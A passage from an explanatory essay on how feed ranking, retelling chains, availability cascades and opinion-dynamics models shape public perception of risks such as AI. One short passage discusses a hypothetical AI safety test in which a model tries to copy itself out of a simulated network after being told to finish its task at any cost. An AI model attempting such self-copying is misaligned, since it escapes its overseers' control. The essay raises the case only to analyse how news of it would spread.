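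These percentages are relative to what people would otherwise have seen. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feeds had the same share, a 57.3% increase would raise political posts from about 25% to about 39% of a feed.

The engagement-based feed also made participants see their network as more hostile to the opposing party, and made them worse at judging what others considered acceptable to post. But it did not significantly change their own posting, liking or sharing. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, which suggests that a small group writes most of them and provides most of the engagement that spreads them.

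Experiments on simulated platforms gave a less reassuring result about behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 participants, in which engagement-based ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. That overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post such content. The Bluesky result is better evidence of what people do because it recorded behaviour on a real platform, but eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

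Participants with the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those with the engagement-based feed, and they judged more accurately whether others thought toxic posts were appropriate. They also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The reason toxicity fell is less clear. Kellogg Insight describes a feed that only reduced the influence of extreme users and did not judge content, while Northwestern University says the feed was also designed to show toxic posts less often. If the feed penalised toxic posts directly, some of the improvement came from that penalty.

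The experiment is strong evidence that engagement-based ranking can make a political conversation look angrier than it is, because the researchers knew exactly how their feeds worked and random assignment means that participants' tastes can't explain the differences. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' imitation of a commercial algorithm may differ from the real ones. Engagement-based ranking could also make debates about AI look more polarised than they are if a few prolific accounts on each side dominate the feed while most users say little.

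### Overestimating other people's outrage

Even a feed that represented every post fairly could mislead people who misread its tone. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs*, found that people tend to see more outrage in political messages than the writers report feeling. Brady describes a field survey on Twitter that asked writers in real time how outraged they were and compared their reports with observers' judgements of the same messages. People who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more.

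The comparison assumes that authors report their own anger accurately, but some may play it down when a researcher asks. Further experiments tested the consequences without relying on those reports being exact. Participants who saw a feed full of messages whose outrage people tend to overestimate thought that the whole network was more outraged, and that its members were more extreme and more hostile to the other side.

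*A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that a data-processing error had duplicated observations in three of the five studies, but reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it. This makes it unlikely that the effects came from a calculation error, but it doesn't show that they would appear on other platforms or for other topics.

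Ranking algorithms and readers' misjudgments of anger could reinforce each other. The algorithms put more outraged posts in the feed, and readers then think each author is angrier than the author would report being. For AI, the most likely result is a mistaken belief about other people, such as that everyone who worries about AI is furious with AI companies.

### Do feeds change attitudes?

The largest tests of whether feeds change people's own views took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. As noted earlier, these users then spent less time on both platforms. Their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

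Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Meta's ranking at the time therefore showed people more uncivil content on Facebook, as critics of ranking would expect, but it also limited some kinds of unreliable content, which they would not.

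Temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm may explain part of this. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made these emergency changes after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud, so the ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment.

Other experiments also found little change in attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that researchers in the same collaboration with Meta reduced either reshared content or posts from like-minded sources in people's feeds, and that neither change affected political attitudes. Experiments on YouTube varied the slant of recommended videos on gun policy and the minimum wage, and found that short-term exposure had limited effects on polarization, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble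 recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

An experiment on X produced a different result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. About 76% of participants already used the ranked feed, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so they could measure the effect of turning ranking on for chronological-feed users and of turning it off for ranked-feed users.

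| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
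| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The policy issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The increase from 37.8% to 42.5% (4.7 points) has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be tiny or quite large. An index combining all the questions about policies and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any single question. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

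Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party, but the ranked feed seems to have changed their opinions about current issues. Such opinions may be easier to change, so studies that measure only polarisation could miss a real effect.

### Why switching ranking off did not reverse the effect

The results for X may explain why the Meta experiments found no change. Those experiments removed ranking from people already used to it, and doing the same on X had no detectable effect either. The comparison for switching ranking off on X included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the comparison for switching it on, so sample size doesn't explain why only switching it on had a detectable effect.

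Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation based on the accounts people follow:

1. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts that they don't follow, including conservative political activists.
2. Some users follow these accounts.
3. After users switch to the chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they now follow.

Several results support this. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Some participants also let the researchers record their chronological feeds. Posts from conservative accounts were about 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in the feeds of those who had not, a difference of 9 percentage points. Among people who switched ranking off, the mix of accounts they followed did not change significantly.

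The explanation isn't certain, because people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started with the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Someone with a strong desire for control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to a ranked one. Random assignment makes the effect within each group credible, but it doesn't explain why the effects differed between groups.

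Experiments in which people leave a platform give some further support, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect didn't meet the researchers' preregistered standard of evidence. In a more targeted experiment, people stayed on X while researchers moved posts with partisan hostility up or down in their ranked feeds, and this changed their feelings about the opposing party.

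### What may carry over to AI

None of these experiments measured beliefs about AI. They covered partisan dislike, election politics, the war in Ukraine and issues such as immigration. People already had strong loyalties on many of these topics.

The findings about content are the most likely to apply to posts about AI, since platforms rank those by predicted engagement too. They should apply best to political topics, such as regulation and layoffs, because Twitter's ranking amplified anger most in political posts.

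Ranking may also reduce how much careful reporting on AI people see. On X in 2023, posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from entertainment accounts were about 21% more common. A newspaper's account of an AI safety test would have been at a disadvantage there, whether alarming or calm. The effect may vary with how a platform treats news.

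The evidence for an effect is best for priority, one of the four parts of a risk belief, because the experiment on X changed which issues people wanted politicians to deal with. But a feed can lower AI's priority as easily as raise it. If it fills up with posts about crime and immigration, a user may rank AI lower among her concerns even though she thinks it is as dangerous as before.

There is much less evidence about probability estimates. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing them, since its topics included concrete forecasts about society. A thousand participants stated their beliefs, read short feeds ranked in different ways and then stated their beliefs again. It concludes that the choice of algorithm can affect accuracy as well as polarisation. But each feed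 contained only three posts, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of ordinary use.

We can't infer from the results on X which way a ranking algorithm would move opinions about AI. Opinions on X moved to the right because the algorithm promoted conservative accounts, and these studies don't show whether any platform favours accounts that warn about AI or accounts that dismiss the danger. The size of any such effect is also uncertain. Many people have weaker opinions about AI than about Trump, which could make their views easier to change, but they may also pay less attention to posts about AI.

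The asymmetry on X could make it hard to detect an effect on beliefs about AI. Suppose a ranked feed introduced someone to several accounts that predict disaster from AI, and she has followed them for two years. If researchers switch her to a chronological feed for a few weeks, she will still see those accounts, and her beliefs may not change. The experiment would then find no effect even if the ranked feed had shaped her view of the risk.

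## How does news of a risk change as people pass it on?

Ranking affects which messages people see, but people also change messages when they retell them. A reader tells a colleague about an article, the colleague writes a post from memory, and a stranger summarises the post. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which the first person reads source material and each later person normally gets only the previous person's version. Frederic Bartlett, who pioneered the method, found that British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture. The two main chain experiments on risk were about an antibacterial chemical, nuclear energy and food additives, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

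### A chemical that almost nobody had heard of

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, passed through 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views, all from the first page of Google's results. That person then talked about triclosan with the second for as long as they liked, the second talked with the third, and so on.

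The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen remained after the first retelling, and three reached the end, all distorted. People also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all the chains, the loss was steepest at the start, and later each piece had about a 20% chance of being dropped at each retelling. At that rate, about 17% of the pieces would remain after eight retellings (0.8⁸).

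Different chains kept different facts. One came to focus on breastfeeding, another on environmental damage and another on Greenpeace protests. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than negative ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth person in a chain made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first, but 24% as many negative ones. If a chain began with equal numbers of each, about 69% of them would be negative by the tenth person.

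This looks like negativity bias, but the participants' existing views may also explain it. They were fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, with an average rating of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Some participants made the message more reassuring. In the researchers' computer simulations, messages drifted towards the view people in the chain already held. Retelling might therefore make AI sound safer among enthusiasts and more dangerous among people who already fear it.

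The experiment is less informative about whether the messages changed beliefs. People couldn't rate a chemical they had never heard of, so they rated chemicals in general before the message and triclosan after it. The more a message's negativity exceeded someone's first rating, the more that person's rating tended to rise (correlation 0.55). But both differences subtract the same first rating, which by itself produces some correlation.

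### Dread and unfamiliarity

People may retell frightening subjects differently from mundane ones. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new they are and whether people accept them voluntarily. The ratings fell mainly along two dimensions:

- Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, like a nuclear accident.
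- Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show its effects.

People want stricter regulation of dreaded hazards than of less dreaded ones with the same death toll, according to *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018). People can dread a hazard even when they consider it relatively unlikely, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example. Of the four parts of a risk belief, dread is closest to worry.

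Loss of control over AI fits Slovic's description of both dimensions. It could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, and it is uncontrollable by definition. The technology is also new, its inner workings are hard to observe, and experts disagree about where it will lead. Other AI risks should score lower. For example, people have known about layoffs and water shortages for generations, and few expect AI to make either fatal. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may also find AI familiar without understanding how it works.

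Fear of AI may partly come from fear of other technologies. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* describes how people who feel threatened by one kind of technology tend to feel threatened by others. Psychologists attribute this to shared qualities such as novelty and dread. But a concern isn't mistaken just because the risk is new or dreaded. It is reasonable to object more to a risk that a company imposes on everyone than to one that mountaineers choose for themselves.

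### Does bringing back the original help?

Jagiello and Hills tested whether dread affects retelling. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, and placed them in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents, about 1,500 words in total, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and then wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the four original documents.

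Of the statements that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food-additive chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded subjects, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two trends directly (p = 0.62). Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, which may be due to dread or to something else about the topic, such as the nuclear documents' descriptions of Chernobyl and Fukushima.

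Participants' own ratings of the danger rose by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between the two topics. People who said they knew more about the subject beforehand passed on messages that were less negative and changed their ratings less.

The sixth person's message had a distortion rate of 20% when that person had read the original documents, compared with 61% when they had read only the fifth person's message. However, reading the documents did not clearly restore the balance between positive and negative statements. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was more negative than the first person's whether or not the sixth person had read the documents, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant.

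According to a University of Warwick press release, the original information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook. That claim is too strong, because the test on nuclear energy compared only seven messages from each branch and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The experiment provides better evidence that the original information corrects factual errors than that it fails to correct the tone.

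### Amplification and attenuation in society

Chain experiments isolate one part of how news of a risk spreads. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a broader framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. In this framework, "amplification" means the growth of public concern, and of its consequences, as information passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, government agencies and friends. It therefore covers more than the effect of a ranking algorithm. Each of these groups selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a new version. The framework predicts more concern when there is a lot of information, when experts argue in public, when the presentation is dramatic and when the subject has strong symbolic associations.

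Public reactions can then have further effects. According to Kasperson and colleagues, radiation from the 1979 reactor accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. They explain such reactions by an event's "signal value", meaning what it seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can make people think that nobody is in control and that worse will follow.

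The hypothetical AI safety test described earlier, in which a model tries and fails to copy itself inside a simulated network, would harm nobody but could have a high signal value. Alarm about it could be reasonable, since a failed attempt can be evidence of what later systems might do. The alarm would be less justified if readers never learned that engineers had told the model to finish its task at any cost.

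The framework also covers attenuation, in which people worry too little about serious hazards. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Competition for attention may be one cause. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025) examined 20 years of American news about risk and found that the "War on Terror" and COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. A war or a pandemic could push AI out of the news in the same way, regardless of developments in AI.

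Reassurance can also spread from person to person. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an experiment in which people in a network could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals. Safe signals were more likely to set off a chain of further signals. When a simulated disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. People may therefore need to experience a danger before warnings spread further than reassurance, and for the most extreme AI risks, that experience may come too late.

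Concern can also fade unevenly. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research in which people saw more risk and less benefit in genetically modified food as media coverage increased. When coverage fell, perceived risk seemed to fall too, but perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year.

### The missing benchmark

We can't say that society has exaggerated a risk without knowing how much concern would be appropriate. The James Hutton Institute's 2019 essay *It was like the Titanic* argues that the framework provides no such standard. Researchers can count the tweets that mention the Zika virus, but they can't tell from the count how many would be too many. The essay credits Arie Rip and Steve Rayner with raising similar objections in 1988. It also warns that calling a risk "amplified" can dismiss a legitimate political demand as a mistake.

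The framework's creators had rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. Rejecting it avoids treating experts as infallible, but leaves unclear what is being exaggerated. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, accept that the framework isn't measurable and describe it as a way to organise evidence rather than a theory. They cite work on the American opioid crisis, where the framework helped researchers understand the muted early response but couldn't establish whether society's responses were appropriate. The framework is useful for listing ways concern about AI could grow or shrink, but it can't show whether the public worries too much or too little.

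Chain experiments have a known starting point, so researchers can measure how far a message departs from the original. But they can't tell from this whether the message became less accurate, because a balanced original may still be inaccurate. The 21 positive and 21 negative statements reflect the documents that Jagiello and Hills chose, not the actual danger of nuclear energy. If a hazard is worse than the first article suggests, retellings that grow more negative could bring people closer to the truth.

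### When concern itself becomes evidence

People who never hear a detailed account of a risk can still notice that others are worried. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this worry can reinforce itself through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people express concern about a danger, others think of it more easily, which prompts more people to express concern.

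Two motives drive the process. The first is learning from others:

1. Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous.
2. Barr has doubts, but believes it because Ames does.
3. Cotton would have dismissed the claim, but takes it seriously because two people believe it.
4. Douglas sees three worried people and accepts the claim without further thought.

Each person is reasonable to rely on the others, since investigating a waste dump takes time and expertise. But Douglas treats three opinions as three pieces of evidence, when at most one person has investigated the dump. This is most likely to happen when people have little reliable information of their own, as is the case for most people with the inner workings of AI. People can also quickly abandon a belief based on so little evidence after a small piece of contrary news.

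The other motive is reputation. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express deep concern to avoid seeming callous. Social pressure can also suppress concern, and Kuran and Sunstein note that it may lead most of a society to dismiss a grave risk. Cascades can also stay within one community. An engineer among AI enthusiasts might keep quiet about her fears, and a campaigner among people who expect catastrophe might keep quiet about his doubts, so both groups would hear less disagreement than exists.

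Kuran and Sunstein call those who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs." They may be activists, companies or officials, and their campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

The main support for this account comes from case histories, such as the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. They show how a cascade could work, but not how often one occurs, because researchers rarely write histories of alarms that failed to spread. A sudden rise in concern about AI also needn't be a cascade, since thousands of people may have read the same report and reached the same conclusion independently. Researchers could tell the difference only if they knew what each person had already heard from others.

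### How far the chains apply to AI news

Online, people often share a link or an exact copy instead of retelling a story from memory, so the steep loss of facts in the triclosan chains probably overstates the loss on social media. The chains are a better model of what happens when somebody puts the story into new words, such as when a company's report becomes a news story, the story becomes a headline, or the headline becomes a post or a remark over lunch.

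Readers can also check the source, which most participants in the experiments couldn't do. Jagiello and Hills's findings suggest that doing so would correct many factual errors about AI, though perhaps not the alarmed tone. But their participants received the original documents as part of the study, whereas an online reader has to choose to open a link. Upworthy's visitors clicked on only about 1.5% of the headlines they were shown. People who care about AI may check more often, but a 90-page technical report takes much more effort to read than a short article.

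Most people also hear about AI from more than one person. Research published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) found that people combine media reports with personal experience and other knowledge instead of passively accepting what they are told. Different chains lose different facts, so someone who hears several accounts may learn much of what any one of them left out. Hearing several accounts would do less to correct the tone if they all came from people with the same view of AI.

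The experiments may also understate how much people exaggerate. Moussaïd and colleagues paid each participant a flat €15, and nobody in either study could gain followers by making a message more exciting. On social media, people can use a debate about risk to promote themselves, as Kasperson and colleagues note in their 2022 review. Someone who summarises an AI safety report for an audience has a reason to leave out the dull qualifications even if she remembers them.

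## What do formal models of opinion predict?

In the retelling experiments, messages passed through ten people at most. Mathematical models of opinion dynamics, the study of how people change one another's views, can simulate thousands of people sharing, reading and discussing messages for months. Although these models can't tell us what the public believes about AI, since almost all of them concern opinion in general or party politics, they can show which assumptions lead to a shared error about a risk, which lead to disagreement, and how large either could become.

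### Selection over repeated rounds of sharing

The simplest model leaves beliefs out and follows only what circulates. Suppose that a share *p* of items about AI is alarming, and that people pass on each alarming item *w* times as often as any other item. Every round of sharing then multiplies the odds of meeting an alarming item by *w*, so after *k* rounds:

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=w^k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

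If 10% of items are alarming, the odds that an item is alarming start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. With *w* = 1.5, five rounds multiply these odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.59, which raises them to 0.844. The alarming share is then 0.844/1.844, or about 46%.

| Rounds of sharing | Alarming share if *w* = 1.12 | Alarming share if *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
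| 4 | 15% | 36% |
| 5 | 16% | 46% |

The value 1.12 matches the pooled estimate for one moral-emotional word. A preference of that size adds six percentage points over five rounds, and a preference about four times as strong adds 36.

In this model, readers would get a wrong idea of how common alarming items are even if every such item were accurate. The model assumes that the preference stays the same from round to round, but readers may tire of alarm, and many posts never reach a fifth round. If the preference disappeared after two rounds, the share would stay at 20%.

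A reader who knows *w* and *k* can correct for the selection. If 46% of the items she sees are alarming, she divides the odds of 0.844 by 7.59 and gets 0.111, which corresponds to a true share of 10%. A reader with selection neglect assumes that 46% of everything published is alarming. Most people are probably somewhere in between, because they suspect that feeds favour alarm but don't know by how much. Someone who guesses that *w* is 1.2 would estimate 25%, while someone who guesses 2 would estimate less than 3%, which is too low.

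Even the correct answer of 10% describes what people published after newsrooms chose which stories to write. It isn't the probability that AI will cause a disaster. The availability heuristic may lead readers to confuse the two, but the arithmetic doesn't show how many do.

### When people favour both extremes

If people share whatever is emotionally arousing, triumphant items gain as well as alarming ones. Suppose 10% of items are alarming, 80% are measured and 10% are triumphant, and repeated sharing triples the weight of the alarming and triumphant items. The proportions become 30 to 80 to 30, or about 21%, 57% and 21%.

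If an alarming item scores +1, a measured one 0 and a triumphant one −1, the average score is zero before and after, but the standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

The average stays the same only because the two extremes were equally common at the start. If newsrooms publish 5% alarming and 15% triumphant items, the same weight raises those shares to 11% and 32%, and the average moves from −0.10 to −0.21. An equal preference for both kinds of excitement can therefore double an existing tilt, which in this case would make AI look safer.

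### Averaging other people's opinions

In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here *x* is a person's opinion, and the weights *w* that each person gives to everyone, including herself, add up to 1. Suppose Ines puts the chance of some AI disaster at 10% and Omar puts it at 50%. Ines gives Omar's opinion a weight of 0.2 and her own 0.8, while Omar gives hers 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one conversation they are at 18% and 34%, after two at 21% and 28%, and eventually both reach 23%. They end up closer to Ines's starting point because Omar gives her opinion more weight than she gives his, regardless of which of them had better evidence.

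As Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, explain, this process leads to consensus whenever people are reasonably well connected. That is hard to square with lasting disagreement. The Friedkin-Johnsen model allows for it by keeping people partly attached to their first opinion:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\lambda_i\,x_i(0)$$

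*λ* measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who only follows others to 1 for someone who never changes their mind. If Ines and Omar both have a stubbornness of 0.5, they settle at 15% and 40%. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that opinions settle at a single stable pattern if every person is at least slightly stubborn or hears, directly or through others, from someone who is.

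*Impact of opinion dynamics on recurrent pandemic waves* models each simulated person's perceived risk of infection as a weighted sum of that person's own assessment and the average view in their household and at work.

### How social influence enlarges a media error

A news outlet or feed can enter the same equation as one more voice that everyone hears. Suppose people give a weight *a* to one another, *b* to a media signal *m*, and the rest to their own evidence *s*. If everyone is alike, opinions settle at the value *x* that satisfies:

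$$x=a\,x+b\,m+(1-a-b)\,s$$

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *x* − *s* = *a*(*x* − *s*) + *b*(*m* − *s*), and therefore:

$$x-s=\frac{b\,(m-s)}{1-a}$$

Suppose people's own evidence points to a 20% risk and the media suggest 50%, so that *m* − *s* = 0.3. With *b* = 0.1 and no social influence, belief rises by 3 percentage points, to 23%. With social influence of *a* = 0.6, the error is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, so belief settles at 27.5%. The media first add 3 points to everyone's estimate. People then hear estimates that are 3 points too high, which adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, then another 1.08, and so on as the total approaches 7.5.

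This comparison assumes that people who stopped listening to one another would rely on their own evidence instead. If they split the freed weight between media and evidence in the original ratio of one to three, the media's weight would rise to 0.25 and the error would again be 0.075. Social influence increases the error only to the extent that it replaces independent evidence.

Most people have little first-hand evidence about whether AI could escape human control. In the extreme case they have none, and the weights *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 add up to 1. Belief then settles at the media figure of 50%, even though each person gives the media a weight of only 0.1. The media should have less influence on beliefs about harms people can observe for themselves, such as layoffs in their own trade.

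The error also reaches people who never see the coverage. Sprenger and colleagues point out that people who don't watch a television channel can still pick up its views from those who do. If half the population gives the media a weight of 0.2 and the other half gives it none, with *a* still at 0.6, the average error stays at 7.5 points. It is 10.5 points among the audience and 4.5 among everyone else.

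Removing the alarmed coverage from a few people's feeds would lower their estimates by only 3 points, because they would still hear from everyone else. Removing it from all feeds would eventually lower estimates by 7.5 points. The experiments that switched individual users to chronological feeds could therefore have missed such an effect, though that doesn't show that one exists.

Social influence also has a benefit. Suppose the correct estimate is 20%, and individuals' evidence varies around it with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation of their final beliefs is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points when they average one another's views and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points when they don't. Using the earlier formula of squared bias plus variance, the average squared error is about 77 with social influence and 191 without it. The typical person is more accurate with social influence, but more of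 the remaining error is shared, and shared errors don't cancel in a majority vote.

If the media only repeat what the audience already thinks, *m* equals *x* in the equation above and the error vanishes. In a model by Sprenger and colleagues, a channel can send one message at a time to people who prefer messages close to their own view, and it gets the most immediate engagement by broadcasting the average opinion. A shared error therefore requires something that pulls coverage away from the audience's view in one direction, such as a preference for alarm. A channel that plans ahead can still shift opinions drastically, as it does in one of Sprenger and colleagues' simulations.

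### When people ignore distant opinions

Unlike the models so far, in which everyone listens to everyone, bounded-confidence models assume that people take account only of opinions within some distance of their own. Suppose five people put a risk at 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% and 65%, and each moves to the average of all opinions within 20 points of their own. The first three settle at 10% and the other two at 62.5%, and neither group influences the other. If they took account of opinions up to 60 points away, all five would settle at 31%.

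Under the same rule, media coverage that puts the risk at 80% would raise the worried group's estimate, while the others would ignore it. Coverage that puts it at 50% would lower the worried group's estimate, and the others would still ignore it. Alarming coverage therefore produces a shared error when most people find it believable enough to consider, and widens the gap between the groups when only the worried group does.

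*Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception* (Moussaïd, 2013), which predates the triclosan experiment, presents a model of this kind for risks such as climate change and terrorism. The model places 2,500 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. The media offer 101 items that range evenly from wholly reassuring to wholly alarming. People sometimes look for an item themselves and sometimes talk to a neighbour. They give full weight to items that fit their current view, less to items further from it, and none to items that strongly contradict it. In conversation, they pass on the item they give the most weight.

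The outcome depends on how often people search and how often they talk:

- When they do little of either, high and low estimates of the risk lie scattered across the grid.
- When they talk a lot but search little, neighbours come to agree and the grid divides into worried and unworried clusters.
- When they do a lot of both, nearly everyone ends up near 0.5, halfway between safety and danger.

In Moussaïd's model, clusters form even though the media are perfectly balanced and no algorithm ranks anything. So if surveys about AI found worried and unworried groups, that would not show that feeds had created them. The consensus at 0.5 only reflects the balance that Moussaïd built into the items, so it is not a sign of accuracy.

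In the model, people with extreme views also know fewer items than people with moderate views. This is because the items are spread evenly, so anyone who accepts enough of them is drawn towards the middle. This result is weak evidence that people with extreme views on a real risk are badly informed.

### A feed that adapts to one user

In the models above, the media signal is fixed. A real feed changes with its users' behaviour, so opinions and the feed influence each other in a loop. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied the smallest version of this loop, with one user and one recommender system designed to get clicks.

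The user's opinion *o* lies between −1 and +1. Applied to AI, −1 could mean that it is harmless and +1 that it is a grave danger. At each step the software shows an article with a position *p* of either −1 or +1, and the opinion becomes:

$$o(t+1)=\alpha\,o(0)+\beta\,o(t)+\gamma\,p(t)$$

The three weights, on the user's original view, her current view and the new article, add up to 1. She clicks with probability ½ + ½*op*, so she is more likely to click on articles that agree with her. The software mostly shows whichever position has had the higher click rate so far, but with a small probability *ε* it shows the other.

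The opinion then settles, on average, a distance from where an unpersonalised feed would have left it:

$$\text{distortion}=\pm\frac{\gamma\,(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

In one set of simulations, Rossi and colleagues used α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, with an original opinion of 0.30. A random mix of articles would leave this mildly worried user at 0.15. The distortion is 0.45, so the personalised feed takes her either to 0.60 or to −0.30, which would make her a sceptic. With these settings, anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 can end up on either side of zero, partly depending on chance clicks early on.

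The shift raises the software's click rate. A random feed gets clicks on 50% of its articles, while this one gets clicks on 77% if the user ends at 0.60. More varied recommendations would reduce both the distortion and the click rate. If *ε* were 0.25, the distortion would fall to 0.25 and the click rate to 60% for a user who leans the same way. A company that judges its software by clicks would therefore have a reason not to vary its recommendations more.

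This feed amplifies whatever each user seems to like, whether or not it is alarming. Across many users with balanced starting views, it would widen the spread of opinion about AI but leave the average roughly unchanged. Davidson and Ye describe a model by Perra and Rocha (2019) whose results fit this distinction between personalising a feed and promoting one opinion. When two opinions were equally common, all but one of the methods of personalising timelines left the balance between them unchanged. Deliberately inserting one opinion into the timelines quickly moved people towards it.

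### Changes that surveys would miss

A feed could also change many people's minds without altering the average or the spread. If one person's estimate of AI risk rises from 10% to 30% while another's falls from 30% to 10%, surveys taken before and after would show the same distribution.

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows how this could happen in a whole population. It extends the one-user model to many users and lets articles take any position. In its clearest example, opinions follow a bell curve, and the software picks each user's first article at random from an identical bell curve and keeps recommending that position. If original opinions have no lasting pull, each user ends up with the position the software picked for them. The population's bell curve does not change, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical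 (root-mean-square) change in an individual's opinion is about 14 points.

The changes in opinion are completely hidden only in that limiting case. If a third of each person's final opinion still came from their original opinion, the typical change would be about 9 points, and the standard deviation would shrink from 10 to 7.5, which a good survey could detect. Lanzetti and colleagues also leave out influence between users and give everyone the same weights.

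Most polls question a new sample each time, so a stable result can't rule out large changes in individual views. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could detect them. Still, a legislature that responds only to the overall distribution of views would respond as before, and the population's average squared error would be unchanged. The harm would be that people's views depend more on chance recommendations and less on their own evidence.

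### A simulation based on French political Twitter

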